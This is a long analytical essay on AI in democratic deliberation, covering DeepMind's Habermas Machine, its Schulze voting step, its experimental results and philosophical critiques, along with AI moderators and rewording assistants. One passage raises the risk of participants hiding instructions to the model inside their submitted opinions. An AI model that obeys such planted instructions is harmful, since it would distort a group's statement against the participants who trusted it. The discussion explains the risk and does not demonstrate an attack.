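### From five opinions to one statement

Participants usually work in groups of five, each at their own computer. They get a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and have five minutes to write their view in private. Most gave reasons as well as a position, and the average opinion was 65 words long.

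1. An LLM reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen candidate statements.
2. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the sixteen, going by what that person wrote.
3. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots, holds an election and keeps the winner. It runs these three steps several times, so that the group has a few statements to choose from.
4. The participants rate and rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
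5. Each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement.
6. The machine drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques and holds its internal elections again. The participants rank the results.
7. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about fifteen minutes.

DeepMind trained the smaller model on rankings by earlier participants. The model scores every statement for each person, and a standard formula converts two of these scores into the probability that the person prefers one statement to the other. If the first statement scores 2 and the second scores 1, the probability that the person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. *Can AI Mediation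 Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, reports that the predicted rankings and the election contributed most to people's approval. The machine's success therefore depends more on how it chooses one of its sixteen drafts than on how well it writes them.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. An LLM drafting sixteen statements may well produce several near-copies. The Schulze method keeps these from hurting each other's chances, whereas counting only first choices would split their supporters' votes and might make them all lose.

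### What happened in the groups

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six (439 participants in all) and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants saw one statement by the human and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and doesn't show that the machine outperforms professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words against 105, and length raised ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the statements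 summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever they had worked on longest, the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques, then compared statements generated with and without those critiques. The groups preferred the statements that took the critiques into account.

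The machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Across the three sets, scores rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so an eight-point rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five discussions. People's own reports are also consistent with a small effect. After 60% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. But after two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have thought the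 statement put their existing view better.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their division didn't change. The researchers describe this as a direct exchange of views without mediation, but reading four strangers' paragraphs doesn't let people ask what somebody meant or point out a mistake, as a conversation does. The comparison therefore shows that the mediated process reduces division more than exposure to other opinions does, but not that it reduces division more than talking would. The effect isn't unique to AI, since groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The researchers suggest that private mediation itself may be responsible.

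The researchers also tested whether the machine simply sided with the majority. They used software that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, and drew a line between the numbers for "yes" and those for "no" on each question. They then placed each opinion and group statement on the line to estimate how much weight a statement gave to each side. On average, 29% of a divided group was in the minority, and the initial statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29. After participants critiqued these drafts, the revised statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.36. The measure is rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own stance. Greater weight in a statement also doesn't show that the minority persuaded anyone. In divided groups, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and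 the minority in 20% to 26%.

Most of these participants came from an online platform where people do tasks for money. For a better sample, the team had the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, without the expert evidence that an ordinary citizens' assembly would hear. Division fell among these participants too. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. There was weaker evidence that support rose for national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions,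 and opinion on Brexit didn't change.

Four of those five shifts went in a direction usually associated with the left, so it matters whether the machine was nudging people. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. That is reassuring, but a test on 200 people could easily miss a small nudge, which would be serious if repeated across a whole country.

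### When the vague statement wins

Imagine that five residents are discussing whether to raise parking charges to pay for a night bus, and that they have to rank three statements:

- **A:** The town should raise parking charges to pay for a night bus.
- **B:** The town should leave parking charges alone, even if that means no night bus.
- **V:** The town should improve late-night transport in a way that is fair to everyone.

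Two residents rank them A > V > B, two rank them B > V > A, and one ranks them V > A > B. The Schulze method compares each pair.

| Contest | Residents for the winner | Residents for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| V beats A | 3 | 2 |
| V beats B | 3 | 2 |
| A beats B | 3 | 2 |

V beats both rivals and wins, even though only one resident put it first. If the town instead eliminated the statement with the fewest first places and counted again, V would go out and A would beat B by three votes to two, leaving two residents with the statement they like least. The Schulze method avoids that outcome, which is a good reason to use it for finding common ground.

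V doesn't help the council decide on parking charges. Everyone can accept it because everyone can read their own policy into the word "fair". Lazar and Manuali worry more generally that people may approve of new AI-written statements because they are "vague enough to obscure disagreement". They also doubt that politics is short of proposals. In a real dispute, somebody has usually suggested the obvious compromises already, and whether one succeeds depends on the interests involved.

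We can't tell from a high level of approval whether the winning statement is a breakthrough or a platitude. Suppose we replace V with a more specific statement: "The town should run the bus at weekends for a trial year and raise charges only at the station car park." The residents might rank this exactly as they ranked V, even though it would be a genuine compromise that a council could carry out.

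Some of the experimental evidence counts against the worry that the machine produces platitudes. Outside judges found its statements more informative than the humans', and DeepMind had trained it partly on ratings of quality as well as on agreement. The critiques also let people object that a statement avoids the question, and the revised versions were more popular. Other evidence suggests that much disagreement remained. In one of the three main sets of groups, the proportion that were unanimous on the underlying question rose from 23% to 39%, so about six groups in ten still weren't unanimous after ranking and revising a shared statement. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement because it reports a "settled disagreement" fairly. That is fine if the statement names the disagreement, but if it reads like V, the residents won't discover that they disagree until the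 council sets the parking charges.

A better test would measure what a statement rules out. Researchers could show the statement to outsiders with a list of policies and ask which ones the group had rejected. If the statement were V, the outsiders would be unable to rule out any of them. Researchers could also ask each member what the council should do now, and whether the other members would give the same answer.

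### Communicating through a machine

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the philosophy of technology, asks readers to picture citizens sitting in isolated pods and making policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. Sætra thinks it is a mistake to call this deliberation, because the machine removes the friction through which people find out what others care about and learn to respect them. Sætra also complains that the experiments measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or sympathise with one another. Bernard Reber, of Sciences Po in Paris, similarly calls the machine misnamed in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, and says that such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than deliberation.

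The machine does pass reasons from one person to another. If a hospital worker objects that the first statement leaves out people who finish work at midnight, the revised statement may mention them, and a car owner in the group will read it. But the car owner doesn't know who made the point and can't question it. The participants may well reach a fair agreement and learn roughly what the others want, but they haven't had to justify their views to each other directly.

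This matters if giving people reasons is part of treating them as equals, because participants in the Habermas Machine give their reasons to software instead of to fellow citizens. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots don't qualify as proper partners in discussion by Habermas's standards, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on and revising their own norms. When a participant writes an excellent critique, the text changes, but nobody has to admit that the critique was right.

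The private format probably makes people's influence more equal while removing one of the ways in which they treat each other as equals. Confident people can't dominate it as they do most meetings, nobody has to keep quiet about an unpopular view, and everyone's predicted ranking counts the same in the machine's internal election.

The objection applies more to the format than to the AI, because a human mediator who kept the parties in separate rooms would deprive them of the same thing.

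Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects to how little the machine leaves people to do. Participants contribute four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone, and the software does everything in between. Palomo Hernández compares this to how factories divide skilled work into simple, repetitive tasks, and concludes that the participant becomes a "political patient" rather than an agent. Participants in the experiments didn't choose the questions either. An LLM generated them from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. But Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

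How serious this is depends on what the machine replaces. Writing an opinion and a critique takes more thought than marking a ballot or answering a poll, so someone who would otherwise only have voted or answered a poll participates more by using the machine. But a member of a citizens' assembly who would otherwise have spent several weekends arguing would participate much less. *Habermolt* (2026), a proposal for AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, instead criticizes AI mediators for demanding too much of participants, who still have to read, write and come back.

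### Agreement as a target

Palomo Hernández also argues that DeepMind has misunderstood Habermas. Arguing with someone in good faith presupposes that agreement is possible. If I have already decided that nothing you say could change my mind, I am only trying to get my way, which Habermas calls strategic action. But it doesn't follow that discussion should aim to produce agreement or that it fails when people still disagree at the end. In 2022 Habermas described consensus as "unattainable" and valued discussion partly because it exposes people's claims to criticism and lets them improve their beliefs.

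The Habermas Machine turns the presupposition into a goal. DeepMind trained it to find the statement people will endorse most, and it always returns one. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), raises a related concern about the kind of agreement a consensus generator would produce and how it would affect people's practical autonomy.

The difference between maximising endorsement and having a good discussion shows up when one side is right, or when a compromise would be unjust. Suppose four members of a group want to close a shelter for asylum seekers, and the fifth, who works there, knows that the residents have nowhere else to go. In a good discussion, the fifth member might persuade the others, or might refuse to agree and say why, and either outcome would be respectable. A system that maximises endorsement is designed to find wording that all five can accept, perhaps about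 balancing compassion with the needs of the neighbourhood. The fifth member can object in the critique, and the evidence suggests that the next draft would give the objection more weight, but the system would still be designed to find wording that the other four could accept.

Palomo Hernández overstates the case in places. The machine has to return a statement, but participants can give it the lowest rating. The charge that DeepMind's idea of fairness is utilitarian is based on an earlier system from 2022, which could choose the statement with the highest average predicted approval. The 2024 version uses rankings to elect a statement. The main objection still stands, because the election is still meant to find the most acceptable wording.

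### What the losers can check

Someone who loses a vote has a fairly good reason to accept the result. The rule was known in advance, the votes counted equally, and anyone who doubts the total can ask for a recount. Lazar and Manuali argue that an LLM removes this reason, because the losing side can't inspect or reproduce the steps that led from people's opinions to the consensus statement. No one can guarantee that nothing else influenced the statement. If the stakes were high, people would have an incentive to interfere, for example by hiding instructions to the model in the opinions they submit. Lazar and Manuali think this opacity especially damages conciliation.

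They aim this argument at LLM aggregation in general, and the Habermas Machine is less vulnerable to it than some other systems. Its elections use an explicit rule that anyone could apply by hand, as in the night bus example. In the stages where participants rank the statements themselves, they cast real ballots, which the losers can recount.

They can't check how the statements got onto the ballot. Suppose the two residents who prefer B suspect that the machine drafted a better version of their position, one that paid for the bus by charging delivery firms, and then discarded it because it had wrongly predicted how the others would respond. They would have no way of finding out. Control over which options appear on the ballot is a form of power even when everyone votes freely among them. A human mediator's mind is opaque too, but the residents can ask a mediator for an explanation and refuse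 to work with that person again.

The two residents lose very little if the statement only opens a meeting, where they can still make their case, but they lose something important, through a process they can't examine, if the council treats it as the will of the residents. So the argument is strong against letting the machine settle a binding decision and fairly weak against using it to prepare a discussion. The case in between, where the statement has no official force but a politician quotes it to end the debate, also deserves some suspicion.

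Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a design that would give participants whose views lose out more ways to examine and contest a statement. Software would link each clause to the opinions that seem to have influenced it. It would test a link by removing an opinion and regenerating the clause to see what changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and each statement would include a line naming the conflicts that remain. Participants would have to ratify the final statement and could veto it.

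Zaghouani would also change what the machine maximises. Endorsement would be one term in a score that rewards covering different viewpoints and penalises leaving out important critiques. In a simplified two-term version, a statement's score might be 0.5 × endorsement − 0.5 × omission. If V gets 0.9 for endorsement but 0.8 for omission, because it ignores everyone's real complaint, its score is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. A statement that reports three residents in favour of higher charges and two against, with their reasons, might get 0.7 for endorsement and 0.1 for omission. Its score would be 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, so it would beat V. These numbers are invented, and Zaghouani's design still needs testing. Someone must also choose the weights, and Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and representatives of the participants agree on limits for them beforehand.

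### DeepMind's reply and Fishkin's trilemma

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues defend AI mediation with an idea from James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented deliberative polling. Fishkin argues that the democratic goals of political equality, mass participation and deliberation conflict with one another. A national election counts everyone equally and includes millions of people, but most of them needn't think very hard. An online forum can include many people and a lot of argument, but organised groups and very talkative people tend to dominate it. A deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it in small groups, does well on equality and deliberation but leaves out nearly everybody. Tessler and colleagues think AI mediation could ease these trade-offs.

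On equality, they propose building fairness into each stage of the machine. The drafts should cover the range of views in the group. The predictions should be equally accurate for everyone, which is difficult because LLMs may misread people who write in non-standard English. The voting rule could give minorities extra weight if the group wanted that. They also suggest showing participants the machine's predictions of their rankings, so that participants can correct mistakes. This partly answers Lazar and Manuali's objection. A resident who saw that the machine had wrongly put the delivery-firm proposal near the bottom of their ranking could challenge that specific error, but they still wouldn't know why the LLM drafted those sixteen statements and no others.

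On participation, they admit that a machine that read a thousand opinions at once and looked for maximum approval might produce short, bland statements, so vagueness becomes a bigger worry with scale. They propose working upwards from small groups. A thousand residents would form a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could read the statements at every level and see where a point had disappeared.

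But a view held by four people at every table would have 400 supporters and still be in the minority at all hundred tables. If each table's statement reflected only its majority, the view would disappear in the first round, much as a party with 40% support in every constituency can win no seats. It would survive if the statements kept minority views in proportion, as the initial statements did in the experiments. Those experiments involved one level and groups of five, so we can't assume that the proportions would hold through three levels.

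The original machine couldn't check facts, so a group that started out misinformed could end up with a well-written but misinformed statement. To improve deliberation, the team suggests additions such as an AI assistant, which might answer questions about the issue before people write or help them put their views into words. The team also describes a more modest arrangement in which a human facilitator uses the machine for first drafts and edits them before a group sees them. Of all the team's proposals, this seems the easiest to defend on non-instrumental grounds, provided that the group then discusses the draft.

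They also answer the complaint that agreement is the machine's target. They use "common ground" to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a conversation, which may differ from what those people actually believe. A statement could record that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a later meeting. They add that the machine should produce proposals for people to criticise and reject, never binding policies. This answers much of Palomo Hernández's objection as it applies to the machine's purpose, but the objection still applies to its training. DeepMind rewarded the system for endorsement, so it will report a disagreement only when people happen to endorse the report.

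Their reply to Sætra is the least complete. They concede that participants who never meet have little chance to build trust or empathy, and say it is an open empirical question whether good proposals and lasting acceptance depend on these. They point to surveys in which most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, hardly any felt pressure to adopt a view, and many said they had learned about other viewpoints. These findings are relevant to Sætra's question about understanding, but not to the one about respect. They also argue that we should consider what people lose when they are left out, since a face-to-face assembly gives fifty people the experience of deliberating together but does not give it to the rest of the town.

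That last point is serious, but it depends on what deliberation means. Tessler and colleagues present the trilemma with deliberation as citizens thinking carefully about issues, which a person can do alone. If deliberation means exchanging reasons with people who must live with the same decision, the Habermas Machine doesn't ease the trilemma, because it gives up most of the deliberation to get more of the other two goals. A town might reasonably accept this if the alternative is an opinion poll, but it would have less reason to if the alternative is a meeting that people would actually attend.

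### Real disputes

The participants in the experiments were strangers paid for their time, and no law or budget depended on what they wrote. Lazar and Manuali suspect that in a heated dispute people would quickly sort the machine's statements by political side. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the outcome mattered to them.

The night bus example shows how someone might not. Suppose the two residents who favour A realise that V is going to win, and lie by ranking it last, as A > B > V. V still beats A by three to two, and A still beats B by three to two, but now B beats V by four to one. Because the statements now beat each other in a circle, the Schulze method compares chains of victories, rating each chain by the number of votes in its weakest link. B beats V directly with four votes, while V's only chain back to B goes through A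 and has a strength of three, so V can't win. A's direct win over B has a strength of three, and so does B's chain to A through V, so A and B tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the two residents have swapped a certain compromise for an even chance of getting their favourite statement or their least favourite.

People who care a lot about parking charges might take that gamble. They could also overstate their opinion at the start to try to mislead the model that predicts their ranking. Using rankings limits how much people can exaggerate, because they can't place a statement lower than last. But they may still do better by misrepresenting their views, and Tessler and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how people could manipulate the machine and how to discourage them.

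When Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025, DeepMind hadn't released the machine for public use, and only its own team had tested it. DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' responses, so outsiders can check the analysis but not how the machine would perform in a council chamber. The closest thing to a practical application that the DeepMind team describes is Supernotes, a related tool for the notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. Early results suggest it can improve the notes. The team also recommends trying AI mediation in neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities, where members have something at stake and would see one another the next day.

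## AI moderators and chat assistants in citizens' discussions

The Habermas Machine keeps the members of a group apart. Other systems let people talk to one another, with AI helping them prepare, take turns or choose their words. These systems fit more easily with the idea that deliberation is an exchange between citizens, although some take over more of the exchange than they seem to.

### Rewording an argument about guns

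Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested more considerate wording to Americans arguing about gun control. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people and matched each with someone who disagreed with them to chat by text. In randomly selected pairs, one partner had the assistant, which ran on GPT-3. It held back that person's first message of more than four words and offered three rewordings, then did the same at every other turn. The writer could send a rewording, edit it, or send the original.

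The assistant used three techniques from research on listening. If someone typed that background checks are pointless because criminals ignore them, the assistant might suggest restating the partner's point ("You want to keep guns away from dangerous people"), acknowledging that the partner obviously cares about the issue, or making the sentence more polite. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

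The researchers then asked people whether they had felt heard and understood, and how much they respected opponents on gun policy in general. The assistant improved both, mainly for the partner of the person using it. As the researchers had predicted, it didn't systematically change people's views on guns.

Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the planned four suggestions. The researchers therefore compared chats of equal length, which is fair as long as the suggestions didn't make people leave or keep talking. To test whether rewording preserved the content, they also sorted messages by subject and found the same mix before and after. But a reworded message can still be about background checks while conceding more on them, so this test can't show that people's positions were expressed as strongly as before.

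### Timers, nudges and a bot called Alex

A moderator manages turns and encourages participation as well as softening language. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform developed at Stanford for Fishkin's deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Groups of 8 to 15 talk by video with no human moderator. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds. Urgent interruptions get 15 seconds. The platform privately nudges anyone who has said nothing for about three minutes, and may mention an argument the group has neglected. Any participant can call a poll on moving to the next topic. The software also scores the live transcript for abusive language, but a human supervisor decides how to respond.

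Most of this doesn't need an LLM. After early tests, the designers chose the visible queue over a weighted one that would have shared time slightly more equally but was harder to follow. Christiano would probably approve, since people can see that the queue treats them as equals.

Deliberation.io, an open-source platform for written discussion, relies more on AI. Enríquez and colleagues, who co-wrote the paper that introduced it, say communities can choose which AI components to use. For platforms of this kind they recommend prompts that make people reflect before posting, civility checks, translation, and suggestions of comments worth reading. Deliberation.io also limits how much each person can post and blocks direct replies, because replies often turn into quarrels. This seems a serious drawback, since a resident who reads a bad objection to the night bus can post a comment for everyone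 but can't answer the person who made it. Software that only removes insults also does very little moderation in the full sense, which Reber (2025) argues in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* includes organising the debate, giving proposals equal consideration and looking for justifications.

Gelauff and colleagues report evidence from a Finnish trial that automated moderation can match human moderation. In 2023 researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, to meet by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or to use the Stanford platform without one. The platform hosted 266 people in 28 rooms, and opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. But moderators in a deliberative poll are told to do as little as possible. They don't summarise, correct mistakes or seek consensus. The trial is therefore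 weaker evidence on whether software could replace the facilitator of a citizens' assembly, who may have to calm an argument and help forty people draft a recommendation.

In two randomised experiments in 2024, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested an LLM bot called Alex that joined text chats, mostly among five people, to raise arguments nobody had mentioned. Some groups saw only the name "Alex", while others saw it labelled as a moderator, an AI moderator or an AI participant. The bot widened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as an AI. A wider range is useful, but a group can hear more arguments without weighing any of them well.

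### Seven minutes with a chatbot before the meeting

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only before the discussion. Their chatbot is a version of Revel and Pénigaud's AI Reflector without the part that combines people's views. The 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, each read a short briefing on a real policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. For the next seven minutes, some talked to the chatbot, some wrote answers to similar questions, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot, which had instructions to stay neutral, asked people what they thought, which parts of that they knew and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

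The researchers measured quality with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates. It scores each message on, for example, whether the speaker gives reasons, respects counterarguments and looks for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, which means that about 62% of them did better than the median video group (50% would mean no effect). They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The whole benefit came from groups whose members disagreed at the start.

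Writing alone made people admit that they understood the policy less well than they had thought, but it also made their positions slightly more extreme. The chatbot made people more ready to see their opponents' reasons. It also led more of them to change their rating of the policy before the discussion began (30%, compared with 17% of those who watched the video). By the end, people in all three conditions had moved equally far and in the same directions, which is some reassurance that the chatbot wasn't steering them.

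The trial's main result is weakened by the use of the same model, Google's Gemma 4, to run the chatbot and score the discussions. People who have just chatted with Gemma for seven minutes may pick up a way of writing that Gemma rates highly. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared its scores with those of a second Google model and checked 108 messages by hand. They found good agreement, but having a panel of people score every discussion would have been more convincing.

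### What equality gains

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI can reduce the advantage that people with time and confidence have in most public meetings, which would serve both equality and participation.

Official language is a bigger barrier than people who read it every day realize. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) describes iDem, a European project that builds tools for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Its researchers found that between 92% and 96% of sentences in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. For example, their software turned a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" in Scotland into one about how many years babies born there were expected to live.

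AI can also help people who speak different languages deliberate together. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where forty people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a summary in their own language, reviewed by a facilitator. Some of the forty could hardly have taken part without translation, and it is hard to see what anyone lost by having it.

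Limits on speaking time are less clearly fair. A 45-second limit stops a retired barrister from talking at length, but it is hard on someone who speaks slowly or is searching for words in a second language. Chwalisz and colleagues object to systems that enforce equal time regardless of emotion or style of speech. Software can easily measure equal time, but a good facilitator might give a nervous speaker two minutes, and the whole room might agree that this was fair.

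The four requirements that Enríquez and colleagues set for AI systems rule out two goals that software companies usually pursue. One is satisfying users, who may prefer hearing that they are right to hearing a good objection. The other is speed, because they let AI shorten the search for information but not the deliberation. Translation is clearly allowed, and so is privately asking a speaker what experience lies behind an opinion. Giving the group a finished list of its own conclusions is not, because working out where the group stands is part of what its members came to do.

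The requirements can also conflict. A civility check serves mutual respect, but it may most often interrupt the people with the most reason to be angry. Enríquez and colleagues rightly say that moderation must not suppress real disagreement. But a patient who has lost their bus service to the hospital might reasonably think their anger was part of what they had to say.

### Moderators or willing citizens?

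A town that wants a thousand residents to talk in groups of ten needs a hundred moderators, and software could fill that role. But a supply of moderators would not address the main obstacle if few residents want to spend an evening discussing bus services.

Practitioners do report a shortage of moderators. Chwalisz and colleagues are wary of replacing human facilitators, but they call the lack of skilled ones a real bottleneck. Gelauff and colleagues' experience suggests that attendance can be the problem instead. Meeting online removes travel and makes it easier for carers to join, but it also makes it easier not to turn up. The platform's designers stopped assigning people to rooms in advance because they couldn't predict how many would arrive. The two problems arise in different settings. Organisers of a citizens' assembly pay a few dozen people to attend and then struggle to find facilitators,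 while organisers of an online forum open to a whole city mostly struggle to fill it.

Using AI to facilitate a deliberation may put people off joining. Sharoff summarises Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch's survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Participants judged how useful AI would be for various tasks in deliberation, such as handling information and arguments. They were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, and people sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. Sharoff points out that participants didn't see what an AI system would produce. They might like it better after trying it, but people who decline to join won't get that chance.

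This is a problem for equality as well as attendance. If sceptics stay away, their views will be underrepresented in AI-run forums, and this will matter most when the topic is technology. Organisers could reduce the problem by making AI assistance optional, as Enríquez and colleagues recommend, though someone who distrusts the software may not want to join a group where everyone else is using it.

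Some evidence points the other way. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment on adhocracy+, a German participation platform, in which software that recommended other people's comments increased participation without making users feel less autonomous. So AI can get people who already use a platform to participate more. Attracting people who would not otherwise join is harder, and probably depends more on whether the council will act on what they say.

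### Meeting in person

Many practitioners think the best part of an assembly happens at lunch. People who have argued all morning discover, for example, that their children go to the same school, and they argue differently in the afternoon. Gelauff and colleagues have good reason to favor online meetings, but they write that they haven't been able to reproduce this kind of bonding on their platform. Chwalisz and colleagues go further and think that trust and affection come first and make it possible for people to change their minds. They cite the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where members heard directly from people the law had affected.

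Enríquez and colleagues accept that meeting face to face remains the gold standard, but argue that it can't reach whole populations and that well-designed online formats can achieve comparable results. The Finnish trial supports the last claim, as does a later trial in Nepal, where audio-only discussions produced mostly comparable results. However, both trials mainly measured changes in opinion. A person can change their mind about fuel tax without coming to respect the other participants, so similar shifts don't show that online groups develop the same trust. An earlier comparison found participants about equally satisfied in both formats, which is more relevant but doesn't measure how they regard one another.

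Enríquez and colleagues also see an advantage in distance, because status may count for less when people can't see each other's clothes or hear each other's accents. That is plausible, but as with the Habermas Machine, the format that gives people a more equal hearing also keeps them from getting to know one another.

This objection still allows for AI at in-person assemblies, where it can provide live captions and translation while members still have lunch together. The objection applies when a council uses cheap online moderation as a reason to cancel the assembly.

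### Whose words are they?

In Argyle and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's restatements gave people reason to think their partner had understood them. A restatement is normally good evidence of understanding, because you have to grasp a view to restate it. It is weaker evidence when software writes it, because the sender may have clicked on a suggestion after barely reading their partner's message. The partner then feels understood whether or not the sender understood them.

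The rule about not shortening deliberation is also difficult to apply here. Rewording looks like help with expression, which Enríquez and colleagues welcome. But putting an opponent's point into fair words is a large part of understanding it, and here the machine does it. A prompt that said "Try restating your partner's view before you reply" would leave that to the person.

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) found that Indian participants judged AI-written comments more constructive than human-written ones in 69% of comparisons, and American participants did so in 81%. Comments that people wrote with an LLM also did better than comments people wrote alone. The AI-written comments were longer and used more connecting and reasoning words, so participants may have judged them partly on how well reasoned they looked. If AI help becomes common,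 someone who writes a short, clumsy, honest comment could seem less reasonable than before, and people without the tool would be at a new disadvantage.

Politer language doesn't imply less disagreement either. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that since ChatGPT appeared, online political discussion has become more civil in tone and more polarised in content. Hostility fell by similar amounts between allies and between opponents, and comments that people wrote themselves also became more civil. Citizens who disagree more sharply but insult each other less may be doing quite well. But a council that monitored only tone would wrongly conclude that its residents' views were converging.

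People have always asked friends to look over difficult letters, and getting help with words doesn't by itself make them someone else's. A reasonable test is whether the speaker could defend the words to a neighbour who questioned them. Someone who picks a suggestion because it says what they meant can do that, and the assistant makes this more likely by letting people edit or refuse each suggestion. But someone who types "no to parking charges" and submits the four polished paragraphs that come back probably can't. Chwalisz and colleagues quote Shutaro Aoyama, who helped to build a reflection tool used in Japanese assemblies and worries about this kind of "ventriloquism with good UX", in which software produces a coherent view for people and hands it back as their own.

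### Practice and dependence

Chwalisz and colleagues judge these tools by whether people can deliberate better or worse after using them. They list seven capacities that deliberation exercises: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability here means the ability to share feelings, sit through conflict and take in other people's experiences. They compare these capacities to muscles, which weaken without use.

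Their test comes from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, who distinguishes tools by what happens to people's skills when the tools are taken away. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements the skill. A tool competes with a skill if people are worse at it once the tool is gone. Software that softens every harsh remark might compete in this way, because its users never practise hearing one. A group would be more likely to build the skill with software that points out an objection it has skipped, since the group still has to answer the objection.

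Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few tools have gone through such a test, so most of their classification is reasoned guesswork. They cite one experiment in which people who had ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading did worse once the help was gone. In Li and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people used the chatbot only before the discussion, and the discussion was still better. But the effect had to last only minutes, and researchers would need to bring the same people back a month later to learn whether they had acquired a skill. A similar study could test whether people who have used Argyle and colleagues' assistant keep restating their opponents' views when it is switched off.

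The framework values citizens' capacities mostly as a means to a more resilient democracy, which an instrumentalist could also welcome. Macedo and Dagger think that exercising civic virtue is good in itself. On that view, a tool can do harm without weakening anyone's abilities. For example, a skilled debater who lets software write every reply for a year may lose none of their ability, but they don't exercise it during that time.

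Some of the tasks that AI takes over are not worth practising. Chwalisz and colleagues think citizens lose almost nothing when AI handles transcription, captioning and scheduling, because doing these tasks doesn't make anyone a better citizen. They think that in some settings the benefits of having AI draft a summary, which members then revise, justify the loss of practice. They are most doubtful about letting an LLM make sense of the discussion for the group. Facilitators told them that groups lose energy when this happens, and one called sorting ideas into themes "the heart of the process".

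### Could an LLM be a party to the discussion?

The bot called Alex appeared to some groups as an "AI participant". Taken literally, that label makes it a party to the deliberation, not just an aid. But an LLM doesn't have to live with the decision, as the other parties do. It is an open question whether that matters if its arguments are good.

Having a stake in the outcome gives weight to what people say and concede. When a car owner accepts higher parking charges, the concession means something because they will have to pay them. An LLM can write the same concession, but it gives nothing up. Sharoff makes the related point that people speak because they want or need something, whereas LLMs learn from the text those needs produced but don't have the needs themselves.

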